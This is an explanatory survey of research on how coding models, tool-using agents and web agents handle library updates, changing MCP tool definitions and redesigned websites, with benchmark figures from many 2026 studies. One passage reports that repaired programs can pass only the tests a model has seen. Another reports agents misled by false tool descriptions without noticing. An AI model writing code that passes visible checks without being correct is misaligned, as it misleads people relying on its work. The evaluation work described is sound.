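An early study of code completion, in which a model continues an unfinished program, found deprecated calls in 25% to 38% of relevant completions across eight Python libraries, as cited in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A deprecated function is one that its maintainers advise against using and often plan to remove. The study gave 28,125 unfinished pieces of code to seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, and used a list of 145 deprecated functions and their replacements. These percentages overstate the rate of failure, since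 a deprecated call normally keeps working, with a warning, until a later release removes the function.

Misra and colleagues wrote 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. Each problem named the release to use, and they tested every answer by running it with that release installed. The strongest models tested this way, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. This is far below what they would achieve on ordinary programming tasks, because every problem depends on something that changed. But the models had probably seen code for these releases, which dated from 2014 to 2023, mostly within the period their training data covered. Problems that needed a newly added function were the hardest, with success rates between 25% and 50%.

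Neither result shows how much of the failure comes from the changes and how much from difficult functions. To separate the two, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tracked every public function in NumPy, SciPy and the machine-learning library PyTorch through 29 releases. They sorted the functions into those that stayed the same and those that appeared, disappeared or changed their arguments. They put about 125,000 questions to 13 models, asking for a missing call in real code, the name of a function from its description, or the full list of a function's arguments.

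GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on changed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. The older GPT-4.1 scored 84.3 and 71.7, a gap about twice as wide as GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the newest models tested, but stronger ones have come out since. In the open-weight Qwen3.5 family, the largest model scored much higher than the smallest, but both models' scores fell at nearly the same rate from older library releases to newer ones.

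The same study tested whether it helps to tell models which library release a project uses. The models first saw only the code with a call missing. Adding a description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the release number as well did not measurably improve accuracy.

Unchanged functions outnumbered changed ones by about five to one, so the release number could not have helped with most of these questions. But it also made little difference on changed PyTorch functions alone, where naming the release altered accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers let the models reason at length before answering, the gains were still small, at 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points. Cipollone and colleagues report that the models did change some answers when they saw the release number, but the new answers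 were about as likely to be wrong.

The description's much larger effect is weaker evidence for documentation than its size suggests, because the description mainly identified which function the programmer wanted, which was often unclear from the code alone. It did not describe what had changed between releases.

Fewer of the errors were also anachronisms than the SciPy example might suggest. When a model chose the wrong function for a changed case, it usually named another function that existed in the right release, or one that had never existed. Function names from a different release made up at most about 2.5% of answers, and usually under 1%. Arguments from a different release were more common, making up around 4% to 14% of those the models gave when they had to list all of a function's arguments. Such a mistake would be harder for a programmer reviewing the code to spot than an obsolete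 function name, because the call looks familiar.

### Why newer training data is an incomplete remedy

Developers already train new models on more recent code, but LibEvoBench suggests that this does not fully solve the problem. The training data of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 run to August 2025 and those of GPT-5.5 to December 2025, later than every library release in the test. These models still did worse on changed functions than on unchanged ones, and the gap grew towards the newest releases. For Sonnet 4.6 on PyTorch, it went from 5.6 points at the oldest release to 11.5 at the newest.

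Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how much code programmers had written for each release by the time of training. A three-month-old function can appear in only three months of code, while its predecessor appears in years of it. Recency also matters. Among models whose training data ended partway through the tested releases, scores on changed functions fell by 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points across later ones. Retraining can recover much of the loss on releases after the cutoff, but less of the loss on earlier ones.

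Even a model that had learned a library's newest release perfectly would fail some users. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which public projects list the libraries they need. Many projects had pinned releases well behind the latest, and for the three libraries in the test, the releases in use spanned almost the whole release history. Upgrading takes work and can break other parts of a program, so large projects put it off, sometimes despite known vulnerabilities in the old release.

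Suppose 60 of 100 projects have moved to a new release of a library, 40 have not, and no single call works in both releases. A model that always writes the old call is right for the 40 projects on the old release. If retraining makes it always write the new call, it is right for the other 60 but fails those 40. The model needs both calls, so it has to learn which one belongs to which release, and that is hard to learn from code that doesn't state its release.

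### Putting current documentation in the prompt

If a model's parameters cannot hold every release reliably, software can look up the relevant pages of the library's documentation for each request and add them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. When Misra and colleagues tried this on their 328 problems, the success rate rose from 48.5% to 58.5% for GPT-4.1, from 48.8% to 56.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 50.0% to 56.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search step found only about half of the relevant documents, so the gains would probably be larger with the right pages.

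Ashik and colleagues removed the search step and gave the models the right page every time. They collected 270 changes that eight Python libraries made after December 2023 and tested 11 models trained on data from before then: GPT-4o mini and several sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to write short programs using the changed functions. When the prompt contained only a brief description of the change, 25% of the programs ignored it altogether. With the full documentation, about 7% did.

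Full documentation was the most effective help in the study, but it did not guarantee a working program. Among programs that made at least some use of the change, 43% ran when the model had the brief description and 66% when it had the full documentation. Multiplying the averages, roughly 32% of all programs both used the change and ran with the brief description, and 62% did with the full documentation.

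The 7% figure relies on another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge whether each program had used the change, and GPT-5 mini disagreed with human reviewers on 8.6% of a sample of 1,000. Also, 97 of the 270 changes were entirely new functions, whose documentation can't contradict what a model has learned. Familiar functions whose name, arguments or output have changed are a better test of how models handle such a contradiction. For these functions, the models ignored the full documentation about 13% of the time, compared with 5% for deprecated functions that had a recommended replacement.

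A coding model can fall back on an older function even when it has the documentation for a new one. NumPy 2.0 introduced a function called `unique_values`. When GPT-4o mini was given the function's documentation and asked for a program that used it, the model called the older function `unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

The study tested small or old models, and stronger ones would probably do better. GPT-4o mini, the best of them, used the library change in 98.6% of its programs when it had the documentation, and 76.6% of those ran. Nearly half of the crashes that remained under the study's best prompt came from mistakes unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors, which newer models make less often.

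Someone also has to notice that documentation is needed. Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch questions, each naming the release, but the model never used the tool. The instructions told it to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching. But outdated knowledge is also hard to notice, because a model can produce an old call as fluently as a current one. It is safer for the coding tool to look up the installed release and fetch its documentation automatically.

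### Replacing known calls and running the code

Instead of relying on the model to derive the right call from documentation, a program can act as a compatibility layer that finds deprecated calls in the model's output and replaces them using a list. This works perfectly for `scipy.histogram`, because the new function does exactly what the old one did. Seaborn's `bw` is harder because it has been split into two arguments, and the program has to select which one receives the 1.5. The program also has to check which release the project uses, or it will change calls that were right. It can only repair calls affected by changes already on its list.

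Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KCoEvo*, combine such a list with a language model. They build a map of each library's functions that records which ones maintainers renamed, moved or removed between releases. The model receives the relevant part of the map along with the old code and uses it to plan and write the new version. On migrations between major releases, the model DeepSeek-V3 matched the reference answer 59.5% of the time without the map and 100% with it. On migrations from a minor release to a major one, the match rate rose from 15.7% to 95.4%. These are the largest gains of any remedy here, but the scoring compared the code with a reference and did not run it in a real project. The map also nearly supplies the answer, so the result is better evidence of the value of a complete map than of the model's ability to manage without one.

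A tool can find errors without a list by installing the project's exact release, running the model's code and sending back any error message for another attempt. On the problems in *GitChameleon 2.0*, this raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 63.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 44.2% to 70.4%. Retrieved documentation gave GPT-4.1 a smaller gain of 10 points. The two methods can be combined, since documentation can prevent some errors before the code is run.

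Ashik and colleagues tried a substitute that needs fewer resources, in which the model checks its program against the documentation before returning it. This check, combined with an instruction to reason first, raised the share of programs that ran from about 66% to about 74%.

Feedback from a test can raise a program's score on that test by more than it improves the program. Misra and colleagues used two sets of tests for each problem, a small set whose errors the model could see and a larger hidden set that decided success. For GPT-4.1 mini, feedback raised the pass rate from 50.0% to 79.3% on the visible tests and from 44.2% to 68.0% on the hidden tests. The gap roughly doubled, from about 6 points to 11, so some repaired programs passed only the tests the model had seen.

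### Repairs that run and are still wrong

Error messages don't help when an update changes a function's result but leaves its name and arguments the same. In Python 3.12, for example, the function `sum` became more accurate at adding decimal numbers. Adding ten copies of 0.1 with `sum` now gives 1.0, where older versions gave 0.9999999999999999. But a program that compares the new result with totals stored by an older version will report a mismatch.

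Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied how often faulty repairs pass the checks that programmers make before releasing them. They built 73 tasks from documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database software SQLite. Most tasks started with a program that met its requirements under the old version but not under the new one. A repair had to restore the required behaviour. The first check ran each repaired program on typical inputs and tested whether the results met the stated requirements. A second check used hidden inputs to test whether the repair was actually correct.

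In the main experiment, the researchers wrote a menu of code fragments and tested every program that could be assembled from it. When tested only on typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding a single input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, cut this to 6.5%. On a larger menu, the same addition cut the rate from 28% to 4.5%. The improvement was large on both menus, but the exact percentages depend on which wrong repairs the menu contains and do not estimate how often a model's repairs fail.

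The first check lacked an input on which the old and new versions behave differently. A typical list of prices, for example, may add up to the same total in both versions of Python. In the study's task about `sum`, even the original, unrepaired program passed the check on typical inputs. The same was true of 18 of the 52 tasks in the main test set. More assertions about the same results would not have helped, because those results were correct. For the extra input, the researchers took the expected result from the old program running on the old version, so nobody had to work it out by hand.

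In another experiment, three models wrote complete programs. Some of these programs ran without error on the typical input but were wrong on the hidden inputs. The table shows the average share of those programs that passed each check.

| Model | Wrong programs | Passed on typical input | Passed with the extra input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 52% | 11% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65% | 11% |
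| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71% | 48% |

GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost model from OpenAI, made the fewest mistakes, but the extra input missed almost half of them (48%). Across all of the model's attempts, the share that were wrong and passed the check fell only from 8.2% to 5.8%. The 48% figure is rough because it is based on only 23 wrong programs from nine documented changes. Chen and colleagues did not have any flagship model write repairs. If the pattern holds for stronger models, catching their rarer errors will require more thorough tests.

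The models' own tests were a poor substitute. Each model wrote test inputs and expected results, but the expected results were often wrong. Tests from gpt-oss-20b would have rejected 61 of 94 correct programs. Tests worked better when the model wrote only the inputs and the old program supplied the results. On the first menu, using up to three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, which was given the release note but not the program under repair, cut the share of wrong repairs that passed to 7%. Dropping the inputs for which the model judged that the old result no longer applied raised that share to 16%, because many of those inputs exposed the change.

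One extra input still tests only one of the cases that a change affects. Newer versions of Python limit how many digits a whole number may have when a program converts it to or from text. A repair can raise the limit enough for the test number and still fail on a longer one. To see how many such repairs pass, Chen and colleagues added to the menu wrong repairs that matched the old program's output on every typical input. Of the 297 in the main test set, 31 passed the input written from the release note and 24 passed the inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, but only 10 passed both.

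## AI agents whose tools are renamed, rewritten and multiplied

A coding model that writes an outdated call is usually repeating what it learned in training. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, depends less on training for such details, because its prompt contains a current description of each tool it can use. When a developer renames a tool, the new name appears in the next prompt, so even a frozen model receives it. Agents still did worse in experiments from 2026 after their tools changed, and the kinds of mistake they made differed sharply between experiments.

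### What a tool call contains

A tool is a function that a program offers to the model, such as searching for trains or adding a line to a file. Its definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters, the values that the function accepts. In simplified form, the definition of a tool for finding train tickets might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get-tickets",
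  "description": "Find train tickets between two stations.",
  "parameters": {
    "fromStation": "name or code of the departure station",
    "toStation": "name or code of the arrival station",
    "date": "date of travel"
  }
}
```

The agent's software puts the definitions of the available tools into the prompt along with the user's request. If the user wants to go from Hangzhou to Beijing, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call:

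```json
{
  "name": "get-tickets",
  "arguments": {
    "fromStation": "Hangzhou",
    "toStation": "Beijing",
    "date": "2026-04-17"
  }
}
```

The model only writes this text. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. The model then writes another call or a final answer. A task may need several calls, with later calls depending on earlier results.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for offering tools in this way. A developer runs an MCP server, a program that provides one or more tools, and any AI application that follows the protocol can connect to it. The application requests the list of tools, shows the definitions to the model and passes the model's calls to the server. Model Context Protocol (2025), the specification in force until July 2026, also lets a server announce that its tools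 have changed, so the application can fetch the new list. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the next version, developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

Suppose the developer of the ticket tool renames `fromStation` to `origin`. Only the form of the request changes, which is similar to what happened when the Boston hospital moved heart rates to a new field. But the hospital's models were given no explanation of field 220045, while the agent's prompt explains what `origin` means.

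### How quickly tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 releases on NPM, a public archive of JavaScript packages. By the latest releases, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. Servers also gained tools, the tools gained parameters, and the descriptions grew longer. The 54.6% covers each server's whole history, so it is not a yearly rate. It also includes small edits, and rewritten descriptions were among the most common changes.

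In a separate sample, Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers, which run on someone else's computer, every week for twelve weeks. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute the drop to compatibility conflicts caused by updates, because the most common errors were "bad request" and "internal server error". But those errors can have other causes, and more than a quarter of the servers were already failing in the first week. Neglect is also a plausible explanation, since *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified over half of the projects it examined as low-value or abandoned.

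The protocol has changed too. Its July 2026 version removed the exchange of messages that applications and servers used to begin a session. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted the same 1,000 randomly chosen remote servers in October and November 2026. Of the servers whose supported version they could identify in November, 73% responded only to the old opening exchange. An application that had dropped the old version could not have used those servers, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to keep supporting it.

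Over that month, the number of unreachable servers rose from 40 to 119. Among servers that had responded only to the old version in October, 62 of 499 became unreachable, compared with 6 of the 127 that supported the new one. This fits neglect better than faulty updates. However, many of the servers share infrastructure, so a single outage could explain much of the difference.

Users have little warning of changes to individual tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the official public registry and found that its records do not include tool definitions, so users cannot look up there what a tool's parameters were last month. Someone who installs a server locally can pin a release of the package, but users of a remote server get whatever version its operator is running. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one registered version, 40.6% had changed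 their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers.

### Five rounds of simulated change

To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues took 123 working servers with a total of 1,272 tools. Many old releases no longer ran, so the researchers simulated updates by having Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code, one change per round. Claude chose from 11 kinds of change that the researchers had seen in real release histories, such as adding a tool, tightening the rules for a parameter or rewording a description. They generally told Claude to preserve what the tools could already do, and used another model to generate tests for each changed tool.

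Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the servers in their original state, after three rounds and after five. The average task needed about four calls, and the prompt offered about 26 tools. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored how fully the agent had completed the task on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows four of the twelve models.

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Fall |
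|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | none |

GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models scored almost the same on the original servers, so a test on unchanged tools would not have shown that Opus 4.6 was steadier when tools changed. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, kept its score because it already failed most tasks on the original servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the ranking may not apply to them.

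Adding a tool lowered the score most, by an estimated 0.96 points. Adding a tool and rewording related descriptions lowered it by 0.90 points, and rewording a tool's description alone lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool reduced the score by only 0.13, and removing parameters made almost no difference. These estimates are rough because a server had often undergone several kinds of change by the time of the test, and Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally among them.

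One of the servers searches for tickets on China's railways. In the simulated updates, its `get-tickets` tool gained two optional parameters, `minPrice` and `maxPrice`, for filtering trains by fare. One task involved checking for high-speed trains from Hangzhou to Beijing. GPT-5.4 found several with the original tool and scored 10. When given the updated tool, it set both prices to 0, so the tool returned no trains. The model kept making faulty calls and scored 4.

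After this change, an ordinary program would have kept sending the old call without prices, and the call would still have worked. The agent went wrong because it read the new definition and filled in optional fields.

The same server's new description of the `fromStation` parameter mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. For a trip from Beijing to Shanghai, the agent had earlier given the city names and received all the trains. After the change, it looked up the codes and searched only for trains between one station in each city, and its score fell from 10 to 5.

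In some of these comparisons, the failure may have had a cause other than the change. Liu and colleagues also describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to fetch a web page after the fetching tool's description was reworded. The fetch failed because the model had added extra search settings to the web address. Those settings had no obvious connection to the new description, and the model might have added them with the old description too.

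### Lower scores on older servers

Simulated updates may differ from the ones developers make, so Liu and colleagues also tested models on real past releases. They found 50 old server versions that still worked and could run 86 of the tasks on them. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the old ones, a drop of 12.3%. The drop was 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that real updates cause the same problem as simulated ones.

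But agents also did worse on the older releases, which tended to have fewer tools and shorter descriptions. If updates made tools harder to use, agents should have done better on these releases. In both experiments, agents scored highest on the versions for which Liu and colleagues had created the tasks. DeepSeek-Chat had written each task from the tools that those servers offered. Liu and colleagues then discarded any task that scored below 9 out of 10 for solvability with those tools, and checked the rest in trial runs. A task that passes this selection suits the tools it came from and will probably suit any other version less well, whether older or newer.

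The results are therefore evidence of a mismatch between tasks and tools, and only weak evidence that agents get worse as tools develop. A fairer test would also include tasks written for the servers as they stood after five rounds of change, and have agents attempt them on the original servers. If agents did worse on the originals by a similar amount, mismatch would explain the whole effect. Mismatch is still a problem for a company that designed its procedures around last year's tools, but it matters less to someone who starts today and asks for things that today's tools do well.

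The agents also kept no memory from one version of the tools to the next. The tools were as new to GPT-5.4 after five rounds of change as the originals had been, so behavior carried over from earlier runs cannot explain its lower score.

Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, avoided much of the mismatch by changing only the number of tools. They added tools in stages, without altering or removing any, and repeated the earlier tasks at each stage. Performance on those tasks fell by 12.1% as the catalogue grew. Ke and colleagues call this "harness-induced forgetting", the harness being everything that surrounds the model. But these agents also started afresh at each stage, so the drop came from choosing or using tools less well when there were more of them, rather than from forgetting.

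Large tool catalogues are also hard to search. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes software services in 42 fields through six versions in which tools are renamed, split or merged, but users can still do everything they could before. The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 42.3% of tasks. Its searches found about 90% of the tools it needed, but only about 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. The success rate is an average over the versions, so it shows that such catalogues are difficult but does not measure a decline across versions.

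### Checking each call and asking for one repair

When an agent's mistake produces a malformed call, software can catch it before the tool runs. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested one such software layer, SchemaShield-Lite, in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

The layer first puts every tool definition into the same compact format, with the required parameters and their types. After the model writes a call, a validator checks that the tool exists, that all required parameters are present and that the arguments have the right structure. Valid calls go through unchanged. If a call fails the check, the model gets one chance to correct it, using the conversation, the tool's compact definition, the faulty call and a list of the errors. If the call named no tool, the layer first has the model choose one of the available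 tools.

In the ticket example, suppose the parameter has been renamed to `origin` but the description still contains an old example with `fromStation`. A model that copies the example omits a required parameter. The validator reports that `origin` is missing, and the model can retry the call with `origin` set to "Hangzhou".

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3.5-9B. They used 300 cases from DICE-BENCH, where the details of a request are scattered across a conversation between several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which has single requests. They renamed or reordered parameters, added outdated examples or marketing language to the tools' descriptions, and introduced look-alike tools with similar descriptions, one per case on DICE-BENCH and three on BFCL. None of this changed what the original tools did. With the changed tools,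 the model's accuracy was 0.717 on DICE-BENCH and 0.580 on BFCL. SchemaShield-Lite raised it to 0.813 and 0.805, respectively.

The improvement might have come just from giving the model another attempt, so they compared the layer with two simpler remedies. They did this in a separate set of runs, so the figures differ slightly.

| Response to the changed tools | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
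| No help | 0.713 | 0.590 |
| Run the same prompt again | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Tell the model that its call was invalid and list the tools | 0.753 | 0.625 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 0.813 | 0.795 |

Rerunning the same prompt is a weak comparison because the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Giving the model the list of tools is a better comparison, but it still helped far less than telling the model specifically what was wrong with the call.

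Some of the gain came from cases that the model had also got wrong with the original tools. These accounted for 10 of the 29 extra correct answers on DICE-BENCH and 12 of the 45 on BFCL. Of the cases that the model got wrong only after the tools changed, the layer recovered 19 of 22 on DICE-BENCH and 33 of 45 on BFCL. As expected, it did not spoil any correct calls, since it leaves valid calls alone.

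Repairs increased the use of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 33% on DICE-BENCH and 47% on BFCL, compared with running the changed tools without help. The layer intervened in 16% of DICE-BENCH cases and 32% of BFCL cases. In a later BFCL run, each repair took 13 seconds on average, which added about 3.5 seconds per case when averaged over all cases.

The benefit depended a lot on the model. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, improved from 0.635 to 0.845 on BFCL. Meta's Llama-4-Scout also started at 0.635 but reached only 0.665. It often left out the tool's name, even when the layer had it choose again, and the layer recovered just 1 of the 11 cases that the changes had broken. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had little accuracy to recover, because the changes had reduced it only from 0.865 to 0.840. The layer raised it to 0.860, a gain of four cases out of 200. Current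 flagship models would probably make even fewer malformed calls in such a test.

Preventing the errors may work as well as repairing them. When the researchers put the compact definition into the prompt before Qwen3.5-9B's first attempt, accuracy on BFCL was 0.810 without any repairs. In this set of runs, they supplied the correct tool to the repair step, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what the method could achieve in use.

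### Look-alike tools and false descriptions

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately on DICE-BENCH. Altering the parameters lowered accuracy by 0.007 (about two cases out of 300), and altering the descriptions lowered it by 0.013 (about four cases). Adding one look-alike tool lowered it by 0.047, almost as much as all the changes together. They conclude that developers should watch the growth of the tool catalogue more closely than small changes in wording.

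That advice agrees with the results for added tools in *MCPEvol-Bench* and with those of Ke and colleagues, but the size of the effect is specific to this test. Every DICE-BENCH case originally offered one tool, so adding a look-alike introduced a choice where there had been none, which is a bigger change than going from 26 tools to 27. Renaming is also a mild change when the prompt gives the new name. It would do more damage to an agent working from saved instructions that contain the old name.

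Tool descriptions can do much more harm if they are false. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the tool definitions given to the model Hunyuan-3-High but left the tools themselves unchanged. In one case, a file reader was falsely described as able to open only certain types of file. False descriptions lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for adding a fake tool to the list and 5.3 for removing a real one. The test was small, and 21.1 points is a net loss of four tasks out of 19. The result is easy to reconcile with the DICE-BENCH one, because a model that copies an outdated example gets an error and has the correct parameter names beside the example, whereas a plausible false claim about what a tool can do produces no error, so the model gets no sign that the claim is false.

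Xu and colleagues also tested newer models than Liu and colleagues. Across two collections of tasks, altered inputs lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's scores by 5.7% and 12.6%, and Claude Opus 5's by 15.8% and 11.6%. Only a quarter of the alterations involved tools. The rest affected the user's request, the written procedures or the earlier conversation, so the drops cannot be attributed to tool changes alone.

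### Errors that pass the check

Among the cases that Qwen3.5-9B had solved before the changes, the validator flagged 20 of the 22 new failures on DICE-BENCH and all 45 on BFCL, usually because the call was invalid or incomplete. Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35% on the changed servers, while malformed calls and calls to the wrong tool did not increase significantly.

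The difference is partly due to the models. A nine-billion-parameter model often fails to produce a complete call when the tools in its prompt become more confusing. The larger models that Liu and colleagues examined made few formatting errors, and their remaining mistakes were of other kinds. GPT-4o-mini's small losses on BFCL are consistent with this.

The tasks matter at least as much. In the tests of SchemaShield-Lite, the agent wrote a single call and the researchers compared it with the correct one. Errors like stopping too early, skipping a step or misreading a result can't occur in such a test, because it ends before the tool returns anything. Liu and colleagues judged whole tasks of about four calls each, and many of these errors can only occur across several calls. Qwen3.5-9B was tested in both experiments. It lost accuracy when it had to write one call with changed tools, but it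 showed no decline in *MCPEvol-Bench*, where the tasks were longer and it failed most of them even with unchanged tools.

The changes also differed, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues altered only the presentation of each original tool and kept its function fixed, while the simulated updates gave tools new abilities and options. A new option can lead to a call that is valid but wrong. GPT-5.4's ticket search, for example, had a real tool name, both stations, a date and two prices in the correct format, so SchemaShield-Lite would have let it through.

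The high share of visible failures on DICE-BENCH and BFCL therefore does not indicate how many errors a validator would catch in a working agent. Even in those tests, the share was lower when the researchers counted every wrong call, including those on cases that the model had failed before the changes. The validator then flagged 63 of 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH and 73 of 84 on BFCL. A company that monitored its agent by the rate of invalid calls would notice a renamed parameter at once, but could miss a price filter that hid every train.

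A stricter validator could catch some of these errors. The developer of the ticket tool could require `maxPrice` to be greater than zero, or treat zero as "no limit". But someone has to foresee each mistake, and checking a call's format can't show whether the agent should have searched one station or the whole city. The software has to examine results as well as calls to catch that kind of error. For example, if a search finds no trains between two large cities on a Friday, that is a good reason to search again without the filters.

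Agents don't reliably notice when their inputs have been altered. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded with the original inputs and failed with altered ones. The model expressed no doubt about its values or conclusions in 27 of the runs, and it did not suspect a problem with its inputs in any of the 30. These runs included every kind of alteration, and models that fail less often may be better at noticing alterations.

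Adding to the setup around a model can improve its planning. On the servers after five rounds of change, Liu and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's score from 6.24 to 6.52 by adding a planning step, to 6.60 by having it reflect on its mistakes and to 6.71 by giving it a memory of past work. The memory recovered almost half of the drop from 7.23, the score before the changes. They report these gains only for the changed servers, so the additions might have helped just as much with the original tools.

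Memory can also leave agents relying on outdated knowledge of their tools, the problem that current definitions in the prompt were supposed to solve. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) describes tests in which agents with memories made fewer tool calls but completed fewer tasks after the tools had changed, because their experience came from earlier versions. Qiao and colleagues found that agents that saved their own procedures improved at first but did not consistently keep up with later versions. The researchers had more success with software that recorded which tools each procedure used and revised only the procedures affected by a change. The software also selected a small set of relevant tools and procedures for each task, which addresses the problem of a growing catalogue more directly than repairing calls does.

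For the price filter, the application could have taken an even simpler precaution by saving the old definition of `get-tickets` and showing it to the model until a developer had reviewed the new one. This is pinning applied to the text that the model reads. GPT-5.4 would then have left out the price parameters, and its call would have worked. If a server withdraws the old name or parameter, calls that use it fail visibly. But pinning the definition does not protect against calls that stay valid and change meaning between releases. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a call that creates a private code repository with one release of GitHub's server and a public one with another.

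## Web agents on redesigned sites

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser by clicking and typing. It usually works from pages designed for people, whereas an agent with tools receives a current description of each tool in its prompt. If a redesign moves the search box or replaces the word "Search" with an icon, the web agent has to discover the change from the page, unless the site also offers tool definitions for agents. The effect of a redesign therefore depends partly on the form in which the agent receives the page.

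### What the agent receives

Software between the browser and the model can present the same page in several ways. One is the page's source code, written in HTML. In simplified form, a search box and its button might look like this:

```html
<input bid="23" type="text" aria-label="Search">
<button bid="24">Go</button>
```

Another is the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's contents and controls that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids:

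```
[23] textbox 'Search'
[24] button 'Go'
```

The software can also send a screenshot, which shows only the part of the page that fits on the screen. In a marked screenshot, the software draws a numbered box around each control. The model uses these numbers in its reply, so `fill('23', 'Biology')` types "Biology" into the search box and `click('24')` presses the button.

A redesign can change one of these views a lot and another very little. If the search box moves from the top of a long page to the bottom, it disappears from the first screenshot, but the accessibility tree has the same line further down. If a designer replaces "Go" with a picture of a magnifying glass and forgets to label it, people still see an obvious button, but the tree lists a button with no name. Developers can also change a page's underlying code without changing how the page works for people. *Affora* (2026) reports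 that agents' completion rates differed between versions of equivalent tasks on pages built in plain HTML and with eight libraries of ready-made page components.

Some redesigns also change the steps a task requires. If the search box appears only after a click on the icon, the agent needs an extra step whichever view of the page it has.

### The same goals on six designs

For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interchangeable designs. The first five imitate Wikipedia, BBC News and large online shops at different times between about 2000 and 2025, and the sixth is a plain control. They wrote 231 goals, such as counting the sound bars that cost less than 150 dollars, and kept the goals, articles and products the same on every design. They used 128 goals for training and 103 for testing, so each test goal counts for about one percentage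 point of the score.

The designs differ in how they work as well as how they look. The encyclopedia's oldest design has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents. The 2024 news design hides its search box behind an icon, and the 2025 shop has pop-up advertisements.

People scored 97.1% on all six designs. The scores are identical partly because of how people were tested. Participants first tried each task on one randomly chosen design, then repeated only the tasks they had missed, and some harder ones, on all six. Nobody checked whether the easier tasks were equally easy on every design, but the results show that people could complete nearly all the tasks, including the harder ones, on both old and new designs.

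The table shows success rates, in percent, for Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open-weight model that reads text and images. It had no training on these sites.

| View of the page | Design 1 (oldest) | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 (newest) | Design 6 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
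| Marked screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |

With marked screenshots, the model's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across site designs, a spread of 18.8 points. With text, the spread was 7 or 8 points. The model did best on the oldest design with HTML and worst on it with marked screenshots, because early web pages have simple code but awkward layouts. Several image-reading models never found the search box at the bottom of the old encyclopedia and kept clicking on things that were not controls.

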